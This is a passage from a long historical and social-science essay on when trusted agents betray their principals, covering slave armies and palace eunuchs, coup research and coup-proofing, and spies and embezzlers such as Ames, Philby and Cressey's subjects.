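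The killers put al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had once been his slave, on the throne. For years afterward, his former mamluks still called themselves al-Salih's men. Their loyalty to him seems to have been genuine, but it did not extend to his son, whom al-Salih had distrusted and kept away from Egypt.

Mamluk officers and their descendants ruled Egypt for 267 years, until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. More than 40 sultans reigned in that time, for an average of roughly six years each. In 1260, a few weeks after the Mamluks defeated a Mongol army in Palestine, a group of officers murdered the victorious sultan, and one of them, Baybars, took his place. Humphreys (2005), in *The Politics of the Mamluk Sultanate*, calls Mamluk politics "a truly Hobbesian world", after the philosopher who described life without government as a war of all against all. Every new sultan bought mamluks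 of his own and wanted to promote them over his predecessor's, so a change of ruler threatened the men who already held power.

### The janissaries

The Ottoman sultans founded the janissaries, their slave infantry, in the 1360s and later recruited them mainly by taking boys from Christian families in the Balkans. For two centuries the janissaries were among the best infantry in Europe. They sometimes rebelled, but they never tried to replace the Ottoman family. A revolt over pay in 1446 helped end the first reign of Mehmed II, who was about fourteen, and in 1512 they forced Bayezid II to abdicate in favor of his son Selim.

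Pipes credits a run of highly competent sultans with delaying the soldiers' dominance until the late sixteenth century. The corps also grew from about 1,000 men in 1400 to 13,599 in 1574 and 37,627 in 1609. Janissaries gained permission to marry, enrolled their sons and took up trades, so they no longer depended on the sultan alone. Because new sultans had stopped routinely killing their brothers, discontented soldiers could usually find another prince in the palace to put on the throne.

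Osman II became sultan at thirteen. In 1621 he led a failed campaign in what is now Ukraine and blamed the janissaries for the failure. The next spring he prepared to leave for Asia, officially on a pilgrimage to Mecca. The janissaries suspected, probably correctly, that he meant to raise a new army there to replace them. They deposed him and restored his uncle Mustafa, whose supporters strangled Osman on May 20, 1622.

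Another reforming sultan, Selim III, lost his throne in 1807. Mahmud II prepared more carefully, winning over the artillery and the religious leaders first. When the janissaries rose against his new army in June 1826, he had their barracks shelled and abolished the corps, and thousands died.

### The eunuchs of late Tang China

In 783 unpaid frontier troops mutinied in the Chinese capital, and no guards came to defend Emperor Dezong. Eunuchs escorted him to safety. In 784 he began putting eunuchs in command of the Shence Army, the main force around the palace.

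The next emperor, Shunzong, was gravely ill when he came to the throne in 805. His advisers tried to give the army to a general, but the eunuchs kept control of it and pressed Shunzong to abdicate. Eunuchs probably murdered his successor in 820. In January 827 a group of eunuchs killed the seventeen-year-old Emperor Jingzong. A rival eunuch, Wang Shoucheng, then used the palace army to kill the murderers and install Emperor Wenzong.

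Wenzong tried to get rid of the eunuchs who had made him emperor. In 835 his allies invited the leading eunuchs to inspect a supposed miracle, sweet dew on a tree, and hid soldiers nearby. The eunuchs noticed the soldiers, seized the emperor and sent their own troops to kill more than a thousand people. After he retired, Qiu Shiliang, one of the eunuch commanders, reportedly advised younger eunuchs to keep emperors amused and away from books.

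Castration did not end family ambition. Eunuchs adopted sons, and Tian Lingzi, who dominated the Tang court in the 880s, obtained a governorship for his brother and later took refuge with him. The eunuchs held power until 903, when the warlord Zhu Quanzhong and his allies slaughtered them. Zhu ended the dynasty four years later.

### From dependence to choosing rulers

The same qualities that made these servants useful also made them dangerous. A ruler trusted them because they depended on him, so he gave them the most important posts and let other forces decline. Isolation and shared training made them loyal to one another, which helped them act together. Eventually no other force near the palace could stop them. In a disputed succession, each claimant needed their support, and the winner owed them his throne.

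The honesty condition shows why dependence stopped working. If the only soldiers near the palace are the ones who need dismissing, the chance of detection and dismissal, p, is close to zero, and their poor outside option no longer matters. The condition then depends on c, much of which was attachment to one man. Pipes finds that slave soldiers typically obeyed the ruler who had acquired them but were often unwilling to obey his successor.

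Pipes coined the word "ipsimission" for the way slave soldiers freed themselves, without any legal act, once they realized they no longer had to obey. As a slave soldier, Sebuktigin said that a slave does only what his master tells him, but he later founded the Ghaznavid dynasty of eastern Iran.

| Force | Ruler who built it or handed it over | Ruler it helped to remove | Years between | That ruler's place in line, counting the first ruler as 1 |
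|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish guards | Al-Mu'tasim (caliph from 833) | Al-Mutawakkil, killed 861 | 28 | 3 |
| Mamluks | Al-Salih (sultan from 1240) | Turanshah, killed 1250 | 10 | 2 |
| Tang eunuchs | Dezong (784) | Shunzong, abdicated 805 | 21 | 2 |
| Janissaries | Murad I (about 1363) | Mehmed II, stepped down 1446 | 83 | 5 |
| Janissaries | Murad I | Bayezid II, abdicated 1512 | 149 | 6 |
| Janissaries | Murad I | Osman II, killed 1622 | 259 | 14 |

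The starting dates are approximate. Al-Mu'tasim began buying Turks almost twenty years before he became caliph, and earlier sultans of al-Salih's dynasty had also used slave soldiers. Pipes estimates that a corps needs at least thirty years to gain power, about the time it takes a fifteen-year-old recruit to become a senior officer. Still, three of the four forces removed the second or third ruler they served.

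Several of these revolts followed a threat to the position of the soldiers or eunuchs. Al-Mutawakkil was taking a general's estates, Turanshah was promoting newcomers, Shunzong's advisers wanted the eunuchs' army, and Osman seemed about to replace the janissaries. Like Caesar facing prosecution, the soldiers and eunuchs expected to suffer if they stayed obedient. A shift in incentives explains this timing better than a gradual corruption of motives does, though years of privilege may have made the soldiers readier to kill to keep it.

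### Servants who stayed loyal

Slave officials who did not command troops depended on the ruler as much as slave soldiers did but had much less leverage. Pipes reports that they almost never threatened their masters. An Ottoman grand vizier of slave origin could run the empire, but the sultan could still send him to the kitchens or have him executed.

Byzantine emperors employed eunuchs for centuries as chamberlains, ministers and sometimes generals. By custom a eunuch could not become emperor, so promoting one seemed safer than promoting a nobleman. Narses completed the conquest of Italy for Justinian in the 550s and governed it for more than a decade without trying to set up his own state. But Basil Lekapenos, the most powerful eunuch of the tenth century, armed his household in 963 and helped a general seize the throne.

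Slave soldiers could also be reliable when they served far from the capital. From 1795 the British army bought about a thousand Africans a year for its West India Regiments, because tropical diseases were killing its European troops. It gave them the same pay and uniform as white soldiers, and there was only one major mutiny, on Dominica in 1802. Pipes stresses that these soldiers served in a remote region, whereas Muslim rulers used slaves to guard the court.

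Dependence alone did not make soldiers loyal. In 1891 a German agent bought 370 slaves from the king of Dahomey for the colony of Cameroon, where the authorities later used 55 of the men as police soldiers. The authorities did not pay them, and the governor cut their food when they protested. In December 1893 officials beat the soldiers' women, and the soldiers then rebelled and held out for seven days.

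### What historians disagree about

According to Pipes in *The Strategic Rationale for Military Slavery*, most explanations of slave armies start from the ruler's need for agents he could control. Patricia Crone's *Slaves on Horses* (1980) instead argues that the caliphs had failed to give their subjects a reason to accept their rule, so they relied on force and on soldiers with no ties to society. In a review also titled *Slaves on Horses*, Pipes objected that other rulers lacked legitimacy too, yet did not build slave armies. He thinks that Muslims withdrew from public life because no government lived up to Islamic ideals, which forced rulers to recruit outsiders. Ayalon considered the evidence from before 1250 too thin to reconstruct how the system worked, and Pipes's own research led him to agree, so both theories about its origins go well beyond the surviving records.

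Pipes regards military slavery as a successful adaptation because it gave rulers skilled and controllable troops. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, emphasize its political harm. They found that Muslim and Western European rulers reigned for similar lengths of time in the eighth century, but that European kings later reigned longer than Muslim rulers. Kings who relied on local lords for soldiers had to bargain with them, and Blaydes and Chaney argue that the resulting limits on royal power made politics more stable. A sultan with imported slave soldiers could ignore local notables. This explanation is plausible, but the two regions also differed in other ways, such as their rules of succession, and we cannot tell from the length of a reign who ended it.

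Neither side can say how often slave soldiers betrayed their rulers. Pipes counts more than fifty times when men of slave origin came to direct Muslim governments, but nobody knows how many corps had the chance and did not take it. In Safavid Iran, slaves counterbalanced the tribal troops until the dynasty fell in the eighteenth century. Chroniclers also wrote far more about the night the guards killed al-Mutawakkil than about the roughly 10,000 nights since 833 when they had protected the caliphs. Historians remember the four famous cases for how they ended, which is also the flaw in Stuart Armstrong's list of deposed child monarchs.

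The records can also make a corps look more loyal than it was, because officers who already control the ruler have no reason to revolt. The Tang eunuchs killed no emperor after Jingzong, but they chose the next six.

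## Why most armies obey civilians and some do not

An army usually has far more force than the government it serves, as the Turkish guards at Samarra did, yet in most countries it goes for decades without trying to take power. The political scientist Samuel Finer argued in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that it is more surprising that any armies obey than that some rebel, because armies have weapons, a chain of command and often more public respect than politicians.

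### How often armies try

The standard dataset comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive, and count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 states, and almost exactly half succeeded.

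Later versions of Powell and Thyne's dataset list 491 coup attempts up to 2024. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses the dataset, counts 245 successes. Adding successes in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failures in Benin and Niger gives about 495 attempts and 247 successes by late 2026. These totals may change, because Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that substantial revisions were coming.

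There have been over 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year) since 1950, and armies have made about four coup attempts per hundred country-years. But the attempts cluster, with *Political Fragility* (Aya and Tucker, 2026) recording 308 between 1970 and 2023 in only 251 country-years, or between 2% and 3% of the total.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh reports an average of nine coup attempts a year during the Cold War and 3.7 a year since. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he finds that the risk is highest in poor countries, in countries with recent successful coups, and under governments that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian. Eleven countries, led by Bolivia with 23, account for nearly a third of all attempts since 1950.

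A sudden loss of income may raise the risk of a coup more than poverty does. Galetovic and Sanhueza (2000), in *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, found that a recession raised the probability of a coup attempt the next year by 47%, which would turn a 4% risk into about 6%. The level of income had only a weak effect.

A country can avoid coups and still have a disobedient army. In 1959 Argentine officers forced out President Frondizi's cabinet, but Powell and Thyne do not count this as a coup because Frondizi stayed in office. They also leave out plots that never became open attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses broader definitions, lists 281 conspiracies since 1945 as well as 880 attempted and successful coups.

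### Africa since 2020

Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell, writing on allAfrica in December 2025, counted eleven successful military takeovers and five failed attempts in Africa since 2020. Mali and Burkina Faso had two successful takeovers each, and Guinea, Chad, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau had one each. In August 2026, soldiers in Niger tried and failed to overthrow the junta that had taken power there in 2023.

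Many citizens welcomed these coups, but few wanted lasting military rule. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) cites surveys in which 66% of Africans rejected military rule, while 54% would accept a takeover if elected leaders abused their power. By March 2026, none of the eleven takeovers had led to a return to civilian rule. Gabon's coup leader resigned from the army, ran for president and won more than 90% of the vote. In Guinea-Bissau, the new ruler had promised to hand over power within a year, but allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) reported on the anniversary that the transition was dragging on and that political parties faced repression.

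The officers who broke these promises were not necessarily lying when they made them. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says he interviewed coup-makers for about six hours each, then spoke to people who knew them, and still could not establish their motives. Some convincingly blamed a president's recent abuses, but he later learned that they had begun plotting or considering a coup years earlier. Others may have meant to leave quickly and changed their minds once in office.

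### Professionalism, culture and punishment

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) argues that armies obey civilians when their officers are professionals, with expert skills, a sense of responsibility to society and a strong group identity. Huntington argued that civilians should let such officers run military affairs but keep them out of politics, because officers with this autonomy will serve any legitimate government. In his view, choosing officers who share the ruling party's views makes them loyal to the party instead of the state.

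Finer objected that the German and Japanese armies were highly professional and still interfered in politics. Professional pride can even encourage a coup, if officers see themselves as servants of the nation and think the government is harming it. Huntington could reply that such officers were not fully professional, but that would make his theory true by definition. Finer thought that officers must also believe in civilian supremacy, and that a country's political culture decides how far they can go. Where the public is strongly attached to civilian institutions, few people would obey a general who seized power. This theory also risks being circular, because a long record without coups is part of the evidence that a country has such a culture.

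Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) applies agency theory to the American armed forces. Officers "work" when they do what civilians want and "shirk" when they delay, leak or lobby to get their own way. They shirk more when they think civilians won't notice or won't punish them. Feaver argues that officers expected little punishment under President Clinton, who was in a weak position to confront popular generals. The expectation of punishment explains resistance to particular policies well, but it cannot fully explain why armies don't seize power. When President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951, he had no private force to back the order. It worked because everyone, including MacArthur, expected other officers to obey the president.

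### Why officers join the side they expect to win

Singh starts from those expectations in *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws heavily on interviews with officers in Ghana. He argues that a coup is more like a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others do, than a battle or an election. Officers don't want to be on the losing side, and they fear that a divided army will start a civil war. Some told him they had backed the side that seemed to be winning even though they preferred the other.

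A simple version shows how much expectations can matter. Let V be the value to an officer of ending up on the winning side, s the chance he gives the coup of succeeding, and c his moral reluctance to betray the government. He joins when sV − c > (1 − s)V, which means that

s > 1/2 + c/(2V).

| Reluctance to betray the government (c), if V = 100 | The officer joins if he thinks the chance of success is above |
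|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 60 | 80% |
| 100 or more | He never joins |

If every officer has a c of 20, the army may obey for decades because each officer expects the others to obey. A plotter who convinces them all that a coup has a 70% chance of succeeding will get their support without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

The Soviet coup of August 1991, one of Singh's cases, shows how plotters can lose control of expectations. The men who detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home included the defense minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB security service. Formally, they commanded almost every armed force in the country.

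1. On the morning of August 19, state radio and television announced that Gorbachev was ill and that a committee had taken charge. Tanks entered Moscow. In Singh's theory, a broadcast is powerful because each officer hears it and knows that the others have heard it too.
2. The committee had failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic in June. He climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called the takeover illegal. Some tank crews joined him.
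3. That evening the committee gave a televised press conference. The acting president's hands shook, and a journalist asked whether he understood that he had carried out a coup. State television then showed Yeltsin on the tank, so officers everywhere learned that the committee was not in full control.
4. On the night of August 20, commanders who were supposed to storm the parliament stalled or refused.
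5. On August 21 the defense minister ordered the troops out of Moscow.

The committee behind the coup lost without a battle. Thousands of unarmed people had surrounded the parliament, and many officers did not want to kill them. Their reluctance worked against the coup, as did doubt about who would win, and each officer's reluctance gave the others more reason for doubt.

Scholars disagree about whether officers also learn from coups abroad. Singh cites a study that tested nearly 1.2 million statistical models and found no sign that coups spread between countries. Ben Hammou and Powell reply that imitators may wait years until a coup looks rewarding and possible. Their main example is Egypt's 1952 coup, which inspired one in Iraq six years later. Their explanation is plausible, but if the delay can be any length, almost any later coup could count as an imitation.

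### Coup-proofing and its costs

Many rulers try to make it harder for plotters to coordinate. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria gave sensitive commands to relatives and members of trusted communities, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the soldiers and one another. The second army only had to be near the capital and strong enough to fight the few units that plotters could secretly recruit, not the whole regular army. Rulers also rotate commanders, so that no general builds a following or learns which colleagues he can trust.

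An army needs the same trust and communication to fight well. Caitlin Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), describes how Saddam Hussein's restrictions on training, promotion and communication between commanders weakened Iraq's army early in its war with Iran. After serious defeats he relaxed the restrictions for some units, which then fought much better. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt (2011) also found that, in wars between 1967 and 1999, states that divided their forces more suffered heavier losses relative to their enemies.

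Rival forces also give only partial protection against coups. Erica De Bruin (2018) found that they made coups less likely to succeed but did not reduce the number of attempts, and that creating a new force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year. Regular officers may see the new force as a threat to their position, as the janissaries did when they suspected Osman II of planning to replace them.

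A ruler also cannot be sure of the guard itself. In March 2021 Niger's presidential guard, under General Abdourahamane Tchiani, defeated a coup attempt two days before Mohamed Bazoum became president. In July 2023 Tchiani, who reportedly expected to be dismissed, used the same guard to overthrow Bazoum. The guard's loyalty in 2021 was a poor guide to what its commander would do when his own post was in danger. Elite units also carried out the coups in Guinea, Gabon and Madagascar.

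Tchiani then had to worry about the rest of the army. Ben Hammou argues in *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) that junior officers and frontline soldiers were suffering the effects of a worsening war against jihadists while having little say in how to fight it. The August 2026 rebels included soldiers from the southwest, where losses had been among the heaviest. A diplomat quoted in Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026) said that the presidential guard retook the capital's air base with Russian help. Foreign troops help such a ruler partly because they do not have to guess which side their Nigerien colleagues will join.

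### The price of a strong army

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) argues that a ruler who strengthens an army to suppress the population also has to pay it more to stay loyal. Suppose governing would be worth 100 a year to the officers and a failed coup would leave them with nothing. If a coup has a 20% chance of success, paying them 20 a year is enough to prevent one. If the ruler enlarges the army and the chance rises to 60%, he has to pay 60.

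A transition to democracy can raise the risk of a coup. The new elected government inherits an army it no longer needs for repression, so officers expect it to cut their pay and numbers. They have little reason to believe a promise not to, and may stage a coup while they are still strong enough. A foreign enemy can make the promise more credible, because the government will continue to need soldiers.

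The evidence supports the argument about pay better than the argument about strength. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler (2007) found that governments facing a high risk of coups spent more on their armies, which looks like a payment for loyalty. Powell (2012) found fewer coup attempts where spending per soldier was higher. The United States has one of the strongest armies in history, yet it has never had to buy off a coup. Togo's army had only a few hundred men in January 1963, when veterans of the French colonial army overthrew and killed President Sylvanus Olympio, who had refused to let them join it.

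The three economists can partly explain the American case, since they do not expect an army built for foreign wars to behave like one built for repression. But in Singh's account, a coup's chance of success depends mainly on how many other officers will join. A large army whose officers expect one another to refuse to join a coup may therefore be easier to keep loyal than a small one whose officers are unsure what the others would do.

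### Belief in civilian rule or doubt about other officers

In the coordination inequality, belief in civilian authority raises c, and doubt that others would follow lowers s. An officer who feels the obligation to obey that Tom Tyler describes may have a c so high that he would refuse to take part in a coup even if it were certain to succeed. Another may refuse only because he thinks he would be alone. Their records are the same until something convinces both that a coup will succeed, and then only the second would join.

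Repeated coups suggest that doubt about whether others will follow is an important restraint on officers. Burkina Faso's second coup of 2022 came eight months after its first, and Mali's second came nine months after the one in 2020. A successful coup shows officers that others will follow, and so many officers seem unlikely to have lost a deep belief in civilian authority within months. But both second coups overthrew governments that soldiers had installed, so even an officer who believed in elected government might have felt little obligation to defend them.

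Established democracies have few coups, but Singh says nobody knows whether this is because officers consider the government legitimate or because effective institutions catch plots early. The two reasons support each other. If each officer thinks his colleagues believe in civilian rule, he expects a coup to fail, whether or not they do. Public opinion may affect that expectation too. Support for army rule in Benin rose from less than 11% in the survey round that ended in 2013 to about a third before the failed coup of 2025.

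The best evidence that officers believe in civilian rule would come from commanders who refused to join a coup that had a real chance of succeeding. After Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in 2022, he and the heads of the armed forces discussed plans for him to stay in power. The army and air force commanders later testified that they had refused, and the air force commander said that the head of the navy had offered his troops. The army commander controlled by far the largest force, and the president was asking for his help, so his refusal is some evidence that he believed in civilian rule. But he knew that the air force would not join and that the United States opposed any attempt to overturn the election.

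## Planned and unplanned betrayal by trusted people

Some officers who join a coup have plotted it for years, and others decide that night. Employees who steal or spy differ in the same way. A betrayal is planned if the person already intends it when taking the post, and unplanned if the person takes the post in good faith and only later decides to betray the principal, sometimes after decades of honest work.

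People who plan a betrayal behave well on purpose until they are ready, so an employer learns almost nothing from their clean records. Screening applicants is more likely to expose them, because they already intend the betrayal and may have left traces, such as a political past or an unexplained trip abroad. If an employee only decides to betray the employer fifteen years after being hired, the clean record up to then is genuine, but screening can't detect an intention that hasn't formed yet.

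### Kim Philby and Aldrich Ames

Kim Philby became a communist at Cambridge University. Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934, six years before he joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. On Soviet instructions he dropped his left-wing friends and built a reputation as a conservative. He reported on the Spanish Civil War from General Franco's side, and Franco gave him a medal. By 1944 he was running MI6's work against Soviet spies. He came under suspicion in 1951 but stayed free, and in 1963 he fled to Moscow.

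Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and, as far as anyone knows, stayed loyal to it for more than twenty years. By 1985 a divorce and an expensive new relationship had put him in debt. That April he went to the Soviet embassy in Washington and asked for $50,000 for a few names he considered worthless. He later said he had meant to do it only once. But in June he gave the Soviets the names of many of the CIA's most valuable sources. The Soviets executed at least ten of the people he betrayed. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

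A thorough background check might have stopped Philby, whose communism was well known at Cambridge. When an MI6 official asked about it, Philby's father reportedly dismissed it as schoolboy nonsense. A check on Ames in 1962 could not have found the debts he ran up two decades later.

### Americans who spied

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research center, provides the fullest public data on spies. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses, grouped by when they began.

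| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Were 40 or older when they began | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| Main motive was money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive was loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Main motive was a grievance, usually about work | 17% | 7% | 15% |

Whether a spy volunteered or was recruited does not show when they decided to betray. Some volunteers planned to spy before they had any secrets, and some spies had served honestly for years before they were recruited.

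| | Intended to spy before having access | Turned after gaining access |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | Edward Buchanan, an Air Force student who offered to sell secrets before his clearance came through | Aldrich Ames |
| Recruited | Ana Montes, who trained in Cuba before becoming a US military intelligence analyst | Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon analyst whom a friend working for China drew in with gifts and gambling trips |

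People who planned to spy often did so for a cause. Montes, who spied for 17 years, told the court she had felt morally obliged to help Cuba. Cuban intelligence recruited Walter Kendall Myers in the late 1970s and told him to find a job with access to secrets. He found one at the State Department. His wife, who never had access to secrets, helped him pass what he learned to Cuba. They spied for three decades without pay.

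Loyalty to another country or cause was the main motive of 52 of the 209, or 25%, which suggests a rough upper limit on the share who planned to spy before they took their jobs. Some of the 52 had no such plan. Ben-Ami Kadish, for example, began work at a US Army arsenal in 1963 but did not start giving documents to Israel until 1979. A few people who did plan to spy wanted money instead, as Buchanan apparently did, but planners were probably a minority of the Americans caught spying since 1947.

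They may have been more common before that. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* reports that ideology declined sharply as a motive after the 1940s. *Decade of the Spy*, a history of American counterintelligence, likewise contrasts the ideological spies of the early Cold War with the mercenary ones of the 1980s. Most recruits of Philby's generation had started before Herbig's data begin.

### Cressey's embezzlers

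For *Other People's Money* (1953), the criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed 133 men in American prisons who had stolen money entrusted to them. He found the same sequence in every case:

1. The man had a financial problem that he felt he couldn't tell anyone about, such as gambling debts or a failing business that he was supposed to be managing well.
2. He realized that he could solve it secretly by using the money in his care. Most already had the necessary skills, because the job required them.
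3. He found a way to justify it that let him go on thinking of himself as trustworthy. Typically, he told himself that he was only borrowing.

In the clerk's inequality, the problem raises G, the gain, because the same sum is worth more to someone facing ruin. A secret opportunity lowers q, the chance of discovery. The justification lowers H, the weight of honesty, at least for this one theft. Cressey thought the justification came before the theft and made it possible, rather than being invented afterward as an excuse.

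Cressey included only men who had taken their jobs in good faith, so his study can't show how many embezzlers planned their thefts. He also revised his theory whenever he met a prisoner who didn't fit it, which makes its perfect fit less impressive. He did not interview people who had secret debts and access to money but stayed honest, so the sequence may describe how embezzlement happens without predicting who will embezzle.

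### Theft at work today

The newest large survey of workplace fraud is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). Investigators in 143 countries and territories each described the largest case they had finished investigating between January 2024 and September 2025, which gave 2,402 usable cases.

| Main perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
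| Less than 1 year with the organization | 10% | $50,000 |
| 1 to 5 years | 45% | $100,000 |
| 6 to 10 years | 23% | $138,000 |
| More than 10 years | 21% | $200,000 |
| Ordinary employee | 41% | $50,000 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 |

The small share of these people who were in their first year suggests that most had not planned to steal when they took the job, since someone who had would probably not wait long. The survey can't show whether long-serving employees are more likely to steal, because it doesn't count the honest employees at each length of service.

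The losses fit growing opportunity better than growing greed. Executives caused a median loss 9.5 times that caused by ordinary employees. Their frauds lasted about 2.9 times as long (a median of 23 months against 8), so they took roughly 3.3 times as much per month. Executives also had less to fear from being caught. Organizations dismissed 52% of them, compared with 75% of ordinary employees, and gave no internal punishment to 12% of executives and 2% of employees.

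Only 4% of perpetrators had a previous fraud conviction, and 85% had no known history of dismissal or other discipline for fraud. But a clean criminal record is weak evidence that someone has never committed fraud. Victims referred 54% of cases to the police or prosecutors, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction, so only about 39% of the frauds that investigators solved would show up in a criminal record check. Organizations that didn't refer a case most often considered internal discipline sufficient or feared bad publicity, and keeping the case private helps the perpetrator look honest to the next employer.

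Employers sometimes ignored what they already knew about an employee. Roughly two-thirds of the perpetrators previously disciplined for fraud, or nearly a tenth of all perpetrators, had been disciplined at least once by the organization they later stole from.

The survey partly supports Cressey. Investigators noticed financial difficulties in 29% of perpetrators, and Cressey would expect them to miss many more, because the embezzlers he studied hid their problems. However, 49% of the frauds involved accomplices. Someone who can share a crime with colleagues seems less isolated, so his account probably fits lone embezzlers best.

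### The critical path

In *The Insider Espionage Threat*, Heuer gives a similar account of spies. An insider needs an opportunity, a motive, a way to overcome moral scruples or the fear of getting caught, and a trigger, such as a divorce or a missed promotion. Most people go through such events without harming anyone, so the trigger matters only in someone already close to betrayal.

Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers added the employer's behavior to the explanation of betrayal in their 2015 "critical path" model. The path begins with predispositions that a person brings to the job. Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* lists these as personality and psychiatric problems, previous violations and risky social ties. Personal, professional or financial stress then makes these predispositions worse. The person starts to behave in worrying ways,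 and the employer either does nothing or responds so clumsily that the person's grievance grows.

Ames fits this path well. He drank heavily, and in 1976 he left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train, but the CIA kept promoting him. He later fell into debt and divorced. Once the Soviets were paying him, he bought a house for $540,000 in cash and drove a Jaguar to work, yet no one acted for years. Living beyond one's means is also the most common warning sign in the fraud survey, seen in 39% of perpetrators.

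But plenty of loyal employees also drink, divorce and run up debts. PERSEREC, the research center that published Herbig's study, calls the critical path a descriptive framework, not a predictive one. Arrest records can also mislead, according to Dark Reading's *Data Security*. More than 30% of insiders who sabotaged their employers' computer systems had an arrest record, but so do about 30% of Americans by age 23.

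Even a good test for future spies would mostly flag loyal people, because treason is so rare. Taylor and Snow (2010) estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit it. If ten of a million employees were future spies, a test that flagged 90% of future spies and 5% of everyone else would flag nine spies and about 50,000 loyal people. Theft at work is much more common, so an equally accurate test for future thieves would produce a smaller proportion of false alarms.

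### The people nobody caught

All these figures describe people who were discovered, and planners are probably better at hiding. A volunteer has to find a buyer, often by contacting an embassy that the FBI is watching, and the "buyer" who replies may be an FBI agent. The Cubans were ready to receive Montes's secrets before she had any, and they gave her practice in taking polygraph tests. Among the 148 spies in Fischer's figures, investigators caught almost 40% of volunteers before they passed on any information, but only 7% of recruits, who had outside help.

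Planners could make up most of the spies active at any given time while being a small minority of those who ever spy. If one spy in ten is a planner who lasts 20 years and the other nine last a year each, the planner does 20 of their 29 total years of spying, so about 69% of active spies at a typical moment would be planners. These numbers are invented, but a 20-year career is realistic, since Myers spied for three decades and Montes for 17 years.

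The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% of those who began before 1980 to 18% of those who began after 1989, a change Herbig welcomes. Some of that decline may disappear as more cases come to light, because anyone who began in 2012 and was still spying in 2015 is missing from the data. The authorities have also begun to treat more kinds of offense as espionage, such as leaks to the press, so the latest group is not quite comparable with the earlier ones. The fraud survey probably overrepresents executives and long-serving employees, because each investigator chose the largest case.

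Hindsight can make an unplanned betrayal look planned. Once colleagues know that someone is a spy, they remember odd remarks and unexplained absences, which start to look like part of a plan. The best evidence of planning dates from before the person had access. Montes's secret trip to Cuba on a false passport in 1985 is such evidence, but youthful recklessness is not. Culprits have the opposite bias, because a prisoner sounds better saying he meant to pay the money back than admitting he took the job to steal it. Herbig warns that spies' later explanations tend to be self-serving, and for some spies they are the only evidence of motive.

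### Old motives and new pressures

Most known betrayals do not seem to have been planned before the person took the job. This is evidence against the idea that trusted people who betray were usually enemies all along, but it doesn't settle whether the job corrupted them or revealed a motive they already had, because a person can have an old motive without an old plan. Kadish had no such plan, but his spying revealed an existing motive. He had grown up in British Palestine and fought for Israel's independence, so his loyalty to Israel was decades old when he began taking classified documents home for an Israeli official to photograph.

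The psychiatrist David Charney, who interviewed several convicted spies, argues instead on his website, NOIR4USA, that employers had usually been right to trust these people when they hired them. In his view, they turned later because of an intolerable sense of personal failure. Ames similarly told an interviewer that he had wanted the money because it showed that "Rick Ames was not a failure". Charney's account is plausible for men like Ames, but it rests on a few people explaining themselves after their arrest, and it doesn't fit Montes or Myers.

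A wish for money or respect is too common to count as a hidden vice, and most people who have it never betray anyone. In Cressey's cases and in Ames's, a new pressure made an ordinary wish urgent. This most resembles an incentive shift, but one that came from the person's private life. Ames had been trusted with secrets for years before he needed $50,000. He meant to cheat the Soviets once, but two months later he was selling them information that got people killed, so corruption may have followed the first betrayal instead of causing it.

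If pressure is the usual cause, employers have to keep checking people after hiring them, and should make it safe for employees in debt to say so before they become desperate. Repeated checks sometimes work. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who blamed his spying on an expensive divorce, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He failed a routine polygraph test in October 1995, and the investigation that followed led to his arrest a year later. But Ames passed two such tests while he was spying.

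## Rulers who could stay in power and states that grow stronger

An employer can dismiss a thief or report a spy to the police, but a ruler who controls the police and the courts has nobody above him who could do the same. His conduct is still an imperfect test of what agents do once nobody can punish them, because he may face a coup, an election or a foreign army, and some rulers who gave up power had good reasons to leave.

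### Famous resignations

According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC to become dictator, an emergency office with almost unlimited power for up to six months. He rescued a trapped army, resigned after about two weeks and went home. Sulla became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC and gave up the office within about three years. The emperor Diocletian abdicated in AD 305 after a serious illness. George Washington resigned his command of the American army in 1783 and declined to seek a third term as president in 1796.

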